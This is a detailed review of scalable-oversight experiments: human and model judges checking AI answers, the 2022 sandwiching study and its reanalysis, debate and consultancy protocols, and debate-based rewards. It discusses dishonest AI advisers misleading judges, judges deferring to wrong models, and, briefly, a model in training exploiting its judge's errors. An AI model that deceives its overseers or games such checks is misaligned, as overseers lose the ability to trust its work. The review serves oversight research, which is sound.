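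The main test was to tell correct solutions or sentences from flawed ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted items that were correct with the share of correct items that were accepted. A perfect score is 1. In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models.

| Task | Human experts | Best model, 2025 version | Best model, 2026 version |
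|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.548 | 0.780 | 0.937 |
| Python programs | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.890 | 0.862 | 0.970 |
| Law | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| Lojban | 0.921 | 0.765 | 0.903 |
| Surgery | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

In March 2025, experts clearly outperformed every model only on Lojban. By the 2026 version, OpenAI's o3 almost matched them, and the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. The medical baseline came from a single clinician, who accepted 56% of the flawed answers, and a panel might have done better. The GPQA and TheoremQA sets had no human baselines.

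Identifying the error was often harder than noticing that there was one. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Human experts matched the reference description of the flaw in 26% of these, and the best model did so in 24% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. Because experts matched the reference so rarely, a low score on these items may reflect an unclear reference as much as a failure to find the flaw.

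Recchia and colleagues point out that the datasets remain useful for tests in which a weak model judges a stronger one. But Lojban was the only clear candidate for a test in which experts must know more than the model. It is an odd one because, although experts still had to assess the arguments, a program could determine the correct answer. Each question asks which of two sentences is grammatical, and the team had used a parser, which checks grammar, to verify the correct one. Even then, one of the two Lojban reviewers challenged 18 of the 48 questions because the language's speakers disagree about a rule.

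### What the conditions exclude

A usable task has an answer that experts can agree on and explain, and that experimenters can follow. Much of the work that people want to oversee lacks one of these properties. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had already trained on the task to some extent. They expect oversight to matter most when a model does something substantially different from its training.

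Excluding questions like the slinky one removes cases in which a model can answer correctly but can't explain its answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a document on a complex topic. A model may correctly favour one word because of many small statistical cues that it can't describe. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate could reward the model for choosing that word instead. The same could happen wherever a model recognises patterns better than it can explain them, and a test limited to explainable answers would not reveal this problem.

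Requiring one clearly right answer excludes most fuzzy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from safety research, where someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model shows about whether a different model is scheming. Many oversight protocols break a hard task into smaller pieces and assume that a person can judge each one correctly. In this example, the piece is a judgment call on which experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate the whole safety assessment. Breaking up the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but that would be hard to show in a test without agreed answers.

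Sometimes the expert lacks information about the user. In the website task that Zhou and colleagues used, the user cannot fully state what they want, and software expertise does not reveal it. The team made the task scorable by fixing a target document in advance, which a real user would not have.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy for questions that are too broad for any one specialist. It uses labels that only rule out an answer. Suppose a case has five possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. A cardiologist may not know which is right but can say that it isn't the heart condition. If each label rules out one of the four wrong diagnoses at random, a model's wrong answer has a one in four chance of being ruled out. The model's error rate is therefore about four times the rate at which labels rule out its answers. If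 they rule out its answer in 5% of cases, it is wrong in about 20%.

At that error rate, researchers need nearly five times as many of these labels as ordinary ones for an equally precise estimate. They also need a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, which a fuzzy task does not have.

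## Did the first human experiment measure oversight or what participants already knew?

Exam questions and reading tests meet several of these conditions, and Bowman and colleagues used both in the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. People who talked to an unreliable chatbot got more answers right than either the people or the chatbot did alone. The team saw this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study oversight with the models available then. In 2025, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues proposed a less encouraging explanation in *Confirmation bias*. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to many of the others.

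If so, the gain came from combining what the people knew with what the model knew. It would shrink as models learned what only the people had known.

### Ten people and a chatbot

Surge AI recruited and trained ten participants, who earned at least $20 an hour. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, and five answered QuALITY questions about long stories, with five minutes for each. Each person first answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 without it. Any skill they picked up would therefore have raised their unaided scores and made the model look less useful.

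The model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Anthropic had trained it on human ratings to be a helpful assistant. The interface did not pass the test question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation, which helped because the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. The instructions for QuALITY warned that anyone who just asked the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

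After each question, participants saw the correct answer, to help them learn which strategies worked. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. They could still have learned something from the first few questions.

The team excluded two people, one from the MMLU group and one from the QuALITY group. Without the model, the one on MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The one on QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

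| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published figures) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and software trained to predict human preferences picked one of the attempts. On MMLU, the prompt also included five example questions with their correct answers.

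With the model's help, participants closed about 55% of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is based on an assumed expert score of 90%. If experts would score 85%, it rises to about 65%.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident answers. This raised the assisted scores to 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY. Without the model, the combined answers scored 66.0% on MMLU and 50.0% on QuALITY.

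### The deference baseline

To show that they caught the model's errors, participants using a protocol have to beat the deference baseline, which is the score for accepting every answer from the model. Beating their own unaided score is not enough, because they can do that by copying a model that knows more than they do.

The baseline for deferring to the model depends on how participants question it. A participant who accepted the model's direct answers would have scored 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY, while one who drew out its best reasoning might have scored closer to 66% and 67%. The assisted participants beat even the higher figures by about ten points on both tasks, so they were not deferring on every question.

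### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

A participant who knows the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong can beat the deference baseline by ignoring the model on those questions, even if they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

The published scores allow a rough check of how far this would go. Suppose that participants either know an answer or guess at random among the four options, and let *k* be the share they know. Their unaided score on MMLU is then

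$$0.572 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

which gives *k* ≈ 0.43. If they keep the answers they know and otherwise accept the model's, their assisted score will be

$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

where *m* is the model's accuracy on the questions they don't know. With *m* at 57.2%, the result is 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the observed score.

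| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers known | 43% | 31% |
| Predicted score, model asked directly | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Predicted score, best prompting method | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed score | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The close match on MMLU is partly luck. With only 100 questions per condition, the standard error of the difference between the predicted and observed scores is roughly 2.5 to 5 points on each task, so the shortfall on QuALITY could also be chance. The shortfall disappears if we assume participants got answers as good as those from the best prompting method, but that method compares 20 attempts, which participants could hardly have done in five minutes.

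The calculation also assumes that the model is as accurate on questions the participants don't know as on those they do. This probably overstates its accuracy on the questions they don't know, because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. Suppose the model was right on 70% of the MMLU questions that participants knew. To average 57.2%, it must have been right on only about 48% of the others, which lowers the predicted score to 70%. Participants would then have gained about five points in some other way.

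Later data show how much people's and models' errors can overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with recent models on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Unassisted groups of three people answered 62.5% of all the questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. The tasks and models differ from those of 2022, so these figures can't be used to correct the calculation, but they suggest that 75.6% is too high.

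The strategy also requires people to recognise which answers they know. Unaided participants did this fairly well on MMLU, where their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 6 points, but less well on QuALITY, where the difference was 17 points. Prior knowledge also makes less sense as an explanation when the questions are about a fictional story. The 31% is what people could find by skimming for five minutes, and with the model they had to split those five minutes between skimming and chatting. *Confirmation bias* therefore applies the explanation only to MMLU.

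### What the conversations show

Recchia's team obtained the transcripts of the 2022 conversations to see whether longer questioning led to better answers. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly (*p* = 0.013), and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages, and it was lower when they had reset the conversation at least once.

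Bowman's team also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and shared those transcripts. The difference on MMLU was larger with that model, at an average of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, the number of messages did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in either experiment. The averages in the original data were 4.53 and 4.54.

This pattern fits the know-or-defer explanation, since someone who knows the answer has no reason to ask. But it would also appear if questioning the model helped. People ask more about hard questions, and they may still get more of those wrong than easy ones. The statistical tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent when they came from four people. One participant who was more talkative and less accurate than the others could produce the pattern alone.

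The deference explanation also has a problem, because someone who intends to defer needs only one message, and participants sent several on average even when they were right. According to their notes on MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before showing it the whole question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not influence them. They also asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies.

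The team published two randomly chosen MMLU conversations, which show how much participants' methods could vary. One question asked for the legal name of a restriction in a deed that limited how buyers could subdivide farmland. The participant asked the model to define the four options and say which one fitted, then reset the conversation and gave it the full question. The model chose "negative covenant" both times, which was correct. This participant had at least checked the model's answer against the model's own definitions. The second participant, whose question asked why the sociologist Max Weber called all knowledge "value-relevant", did little more than defer to the model. They asked it the question three times in slightly different forms and then accepted the option it recommended, which was also correct.

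A larger study also found that talking to a model differs from copying its answers. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer 396 MMLU questions. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. This makes it less likely that users just passed on what the model would have said. It also complicates the deference baseline, because a person may phrase a question differently from the researchers and get a different answer to defer to.

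### Chat without much knowledge to add

Recchia's team then ran an experiment in which participants would have little useful knowledge of their own. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked each of them four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly when asked directly.

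Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave their final probabilities. The tutorial taught them the strategies the 2022 participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. It also told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

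| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, before the chat | 55% | 51–58% |
| All participants, after the chat | 71% | 68–74% |
| Those who saw no prepared arguments | 69% | 65–73% |
| Those who saw arguments for both answers | 73% | 69–77% |
| Deference baseline | 75% | – |

Participants were 16 points more accurate with the chat than without it. But they would have done better still by accepting every answer the model had given when asked directly, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.007).

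Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and according to the published counts, 72 of them got it right. Tossing a coin would have produced about 96 right answers. On the questions that the model had answered correctly, participants were right about 82% of the time. Across all 768 answers, they corrected 72 of the model's errors but replaced about 103 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

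Some of the 72 corrections did reflect scrutiny. In 40 of them, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, though it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. The remaining 12 included apparent slips, one case of prior knowledge and six in which the participant learned nothing useful.

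Reading arguments for both answers helped participants on the questions that the model had got wrong (*p* < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison. The arguments did not produce a significant improvement overall. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and their final probabilities were less accurate. The model was right three quarters of the time, so anything that made people trust it less also made them less accurate on the questions it got right. A protocol that helps people catch errors could therefore fail a test that reports only average accuracy.

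These participants would have scored slightly higher with the know-or-defer strategy. Their unaided score of 55% on two-option questions implies that they knew about 10% of the answers, and deferring on the rest would have given them 77.5%. The experiment therefore shows that open-ended questioning, even with good advice on how to do it, did not beat deference when people had little knowledge to contribute. It does not show that people in 2022 used the know-or-defer strategy.

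### Twenty minutes of research

Prolific participants had spent a median of only seven minutes on each question and could not check anything outside the chat. For a second study, Recchia's team hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short trial version. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 for the whole group before bonuses.

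The questions again covered surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban. For each one, participants gave an initial probability and then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI systems, and then gave a third. Half of them also received six questions to research that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

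One Lojban question was which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. According to GPT-4, one used the word for crying and the other used the word for screaming. Its suggested research included looking up both words.

The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, both close to the 75% they would have scored by deferring. The study had enough participants to detect an improvement of about eight points, so it could have missed a smaller one. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts later judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Poor suggestions may therefore explain the result as well as any bias in the participants.

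More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after the online research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that no information specifically disputed the AI's answer, so it had to be correct.

Recchia's team attributes the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as more evidence came in. But the set had only 12 wrong answers, so misleading web pages on a few topics could have produced the same rise. Participants did move more strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, so they were getting some useful information. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in the second wave,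 which offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

A small comparison group suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer first may have lowered participants' scores. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output and averaged 73%. If the main group had done equally good research and deferred to GPT-4 only when that research left them guessing, the earlier calculation predicts a score of 86.5%. Instead, participants using both research and GPT-4 scored 73% to 74%, no better than either alone. The prediction again assumes that research and GPT-4 make independent errors, which is unlikely. The ten people's scores also ranged from 50% to 90%, and the researchers had not assigned them to the group at random.

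### Which explanation fits better?

The answer seems to differ between the two tasks. On QuALITY, participants scored well above the model's direct answers, and they could check the model by searching the story for its quotations. This is a kind of oversight, but it works only when supervisors have a text they can trust and understand. On MMLU, participants had no such text, and prior knowledge combined with deference to the model could account for most or all of the gain.

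Bowman and colleagues did not report how often participants were right on the questions that the model got wrong. Comparing that figure with unaided scores on the same questions would help to show whether the experiment measured oversight or what participants already knew. If participants only kept what they knew, talking to the model should not have improved their scores on those questions. The team could not have made this comparison directly because it used separate samples of questions for the aided and unaided conditions.

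The later experiments can't show what the 2022 participants did, because too much had changed. Surge's participants had training, answered 100 questions with the model and saw the correct answer after each one, while those on Prolific answered only four and weren't shown the correct answers. The model and the unaided participants were also level on MMLU in 2022, whereas the model was 20 points ahead in the first of the later studies. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The results may therefore differ more because of the gap in ability between the people and the model than because of how carefully people questioned it.

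The original paper gave six reasons not to conclude from its headline scores that ordinary chat would be enough to oversee more capable models. The design was simplified, the answers were revealed, and the model had already been trained on multiple-choice questions. Chat also draws out only what a model will say when asked, and excluding the two strongest participants made it harder to see cases in which the model fails to help. Finally, participants were sometimes confident and wrong.

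On 84 of the MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. None of the six points is exactly the know-or-defer explanation, although the one about exclusions is close. The team excluded the people who knew the most, but on the simple assumptions above, those who remained still knew about 43% of the answers.

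Recchia's team is also cautious. *Confirmation bias* says only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the 2022 gains, and it limits its null results to the simple protocols and settings it tested. The researchers did not test multi-round debate, and note that expert judges might be less prone to the bias.

### How much people still add

If the gains in 2022 came largely from what people knew and the model didn't, they should be harder to repeat with newer models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could still add to GPT-5-mini's performance. The model was wrong and the majority of human raters right on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points. The study chose between them by stated confidence, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.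 GPT-5-mini also scored 80.6% by itself on difficult QuALITY questions, more than the assisted participants scored in 2022, though on a different selection of questions.

Such a rule can work better when people have more to add. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found that people with AI assistance did better than people without it but did not beat the model alone. Combining human and model judgments according to confidence did beat the model. This resembles the know-or-defer strategy, except that a fixed rule decides when to defer.

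Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement than Xu's team did. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of their questions, though the researchers had chosen tasks on which models did badly. In one condition, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, even though people caught far fewer errors.

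## Why do experiments on debate reach different conclusions?

When raters saw a model's explanation of its own answer, they caught fewer of its mistakes. Debate should prevent this by adding an opponent that gains from exposing those mistakes. Three sets of experiments between 2022 and 2024 tested debate on questions about the long stories in QuALITY. The first found no benefit, and the other two found large ones. A fourth team tested debate on many kinds of task and found that the benefit varied between them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judges could read and what each team compared debate with.

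### Written arguments beside the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

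The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. The other questions showed the same pattern.

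The quotations therefore seemed to help, and the arguments added nothing. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Those judges did no worse than the ones who used the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs replies, because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they paid writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the first arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the team changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were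 at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotations they chose. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges knew almost nothing at the start, and in 91% of sessions their first probability was between 45% and 55%.

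Judges reached the right answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, in which one adviser defended an assigned answer. The team used the debaters' ratings of the answer key to estimate that an expert would score about 92.5%. Debate therefore closed 80% of the gap between random guessing (50%) and the expert's estimated score, while consultancy closed 56%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

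In one published debate about a story, the judge had to decide whether a Russian spy who sells small arms to Cubans wanted to make trouble for the Americans or to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The dishonest debater quoted the spy saying that he favoured any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge leaned towards the first answer. The honest debater claimed that the spy had framed the Cubans and, when the judge eventually asked how, quoted a later passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then ended the debate, 99% confident in the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a judge who heard only the dishonest side got it wrong. Michael and colleagues picked this example because it was interesting, so it does not show how often debates go this way.

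The ten-point advantage is uncertain because it was barely significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges), and a study of this size had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 256 sessions of each kind. Even the existing data was slow to collect. The team roughly estimated that each human debate took two hours of people's time, so the 154 debates alone took about 300 hours. Nearly a year passed between the first pilots and the final results.

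The team also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with human judges. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and judges found that it engaged poorly with its opponent. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

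The samples are too small to establish that debate works with skilled debaters and fails with weak ones. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for the GPT-4 difference runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. GPT-4 debates could have had the same advantage as human ones without this experiment detecting it.

### Model debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the story hidden from the judges but used stronger language models as debaters throughout. The judges were people and weaker language models, and the people spent more than a thousand hours judging. Human judges scored 88% after debate and 60% without help, while model judges scored 76% after debate and 48% without help.

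Khan's team also varied how persuasive the debaters were. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, part of this difference came from a model judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues also used model judges, but added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and questions about images. Debate gave mixed results on the tasks without a hidden text. Michael says in his talk that there were no positive results on closed-book tests such as GPQA and MMLU, in which nobody has a source text to consult.

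| Study | Judges | Debaters | Judge's access to the text | Comparison | Debate v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn | 194 crowd workers | People | Whole story, 90 seconds | Story and quotations, no arguments | 71.7% v 73.3% |
| Parrish, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | People | Whole story, 5 minutes | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72.2% v 74.8% |
| Michael | People | People | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 84% v 74% |
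| Michael | People | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 78% v 80% |
| Khan | People | Models | Quotations only | No help | 88% v 60% |
| Khan | Weaker models | Models | Quotations only | No help | 76% v 48% |
| Kenton | Weaker models | Models | Depends on the task | Direct answering | Better with hidden text, mixed otherwise |

The first row covers only the half of the questions described above.

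### How the comparison changes the result

Suppose debate brings judges to 80% accuracy. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the judges would have done with a single adviser, which in turn depends on how often that adviser is right. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Let *h* be the judge's accuracy on those questions and *d* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

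$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = c\,h + (1-c)\,d$$

A judge who always trusts the consultant has *h* = 1 and *d* = 0, so the judge's accuracy equals *c*. If the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong side half the time, this judge scores 50%, and debate looks 30 points better. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80%, and debate adds nothing, even though the debates are the same.

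| Judge | Assigned consultant, right 50% of the time | Open consultant, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the consultant | 50% | 80% |
| Trusts the consultant 90% of the time | 50% | 74% |
| Judges of Michael's human consultants | 74% | 82% |

The last row applies the formula to real data. Human judges in the Michael experiment were right 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant and 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% with an honest one. At those rates, a consultant who chose which side to argue, and chose correctly about 86% of the time, would bring judges to 84%, the same as debate. The human consultants had read the story, so they could probably have chosen correctly at least that often. This estimate is rough because judges who expected an honest adviser would have been more trusting.

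Assigned consultancy can be a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy in which the model chooses its side. GPT-4 lied so unconvincingly that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer. By the same formula, if it had chosen its side and been right 80% of the time, the consultancy score would have fallen from about 80% to 77%.

Both comparisons are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether debate protects a judge from an adviser who may be trying to deceive, so an assigned consultant was a suitable opponent. A developer deciding whether to add debate to an assistant that is usually right needs to compare debate with an open consultant. *Confirmation bias* notes that even an open consultant with no special training in persuasion has proved hard to beat reliably. A consultant trained to convince its judge would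 be a harder test for debate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, directly measured the effect of changing what debate is compared with. They trained a model to debate and tested it against several forms of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge read a case for only one answer. In double consultancy, the judge read a case for each answer, but the two advisers did not respond to each other.

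| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 62.0% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both the easy and the hard questions. Most of that gain came from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the sides respond to each other added 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones.

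### Which design differences explain the disagreements?

The Parrish and Michael results conflict less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues gave every judge in the main comparison the story and both sides' quotations, then measured how much the arguments helped. Michael and colleagues gave judges no story and measured how much it helped to hear from an opponent as well as a single adviser. The benefit measured in the Michael experiment therefore includes the opponent's quotations, which the Parrish judges had even when they saw no arguments.

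Access to the story also matters because a judge who can skim it may pay little attention to the debaters. With the story alone, the crowd workers were already right about two thirds of the time. The judges in the Michael experiment started with a 50% chance of being right and had to rely on the debate.

When the story was hidden, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. More quoted text therefore does not by itself explain debate's success, which seems to depend on who chooses the quotations. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to supply. The experiment cannot show how much the arguments contributed, because no judges saw both sides' quotations without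 them.

Michael and colleagues also credit open-ended exchanges and the judge's freedom to ask questions, based on evidence from human debates. In pilots where judges couldn't ask questions, they were sometimes left with basic confusions, and in a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly, judges had stopped after one round. In model debates, however, Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. Rebuttals didn't help the human judges in Parrish's study either, although those judges couldn't ask questions.

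The difference in judges' access to information is the explanation that best fits the contrast between Khan and Kenton. A debater can quote information the judge hasn't seen, but a quotation can't supply understanding the judge lacks. Debaters therefore have a harder job when the judge can already see everything, as in OpenAI's physics debates.

The *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate with judges who did not understand the subject. People who could not program judged coding questions while two language models argued for opposing answers. However, models trained on human feedback often refuse to defend an answer they would rate as wrong. The dishonest side then argues weakly, which makes the judge's task easier than it would be against a debater trying hard to deceive.

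### Debate as a source of rewards

Two papers from 2026 removed some of these design problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hid nothing from the judge and assigned no debater a false position. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree and explains why. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training, but Elasky and colleagues tested the labels without training a model on them.

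The comparison condition was open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Software could check every solution, so no experts were needed.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for right solutions and the F1 score for wrong ones. This measure gives little credit to a judge that simply defers to the proposer. If the proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it never identifies a wrong solution. Gains in the table are in percentage points of macro-F1. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for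 debate second.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

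The first three gains were statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them.

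This explanation is plausible, but five pairings can't establish it. Both conditions held in all three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough. Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they could not fully separate it from differences in general ability. Their own online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, instead attributes the gains to the judge being above a threshold of capability. But the paper found that a judge's raw ability did not predict the result. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't settle which explanation is right either.

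In the successful pairings, the whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and removing all later replies made no measurable difference. In the code experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, a second consultant did not work as well as a critic, which seems to conflict with Arnesen's strong results for double consultancy. The results probably differ because Arnesen's second adviser defended the opposite answer, while the extra consultant in the Elasky experiment argued only for its own solution and did not examine the first one.

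In the successful pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards a model for flawed work. But better labels may not lead to a better model, since a model in training can learn to exploit the errors its judge still makes.

### Resolving disagreements instead of arguing

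In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues let the advisers change their answers. Two adviser models first answered a question independently. If they disagreed, they looked for the claim their disagreement depended on, exchanged arguments about it for up to five rounds, and could adopt each other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave the final answer. In the debate condition, each adviser had to defend its original answer throughout.

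The team used questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two pairs of advisers and two weak judges. Averaged over all 12 combinations, judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. They scored 57.0% when they read separate arguments from both advisers, who did not respond to each other, so the exchange in debate seems to have lowered their scores.

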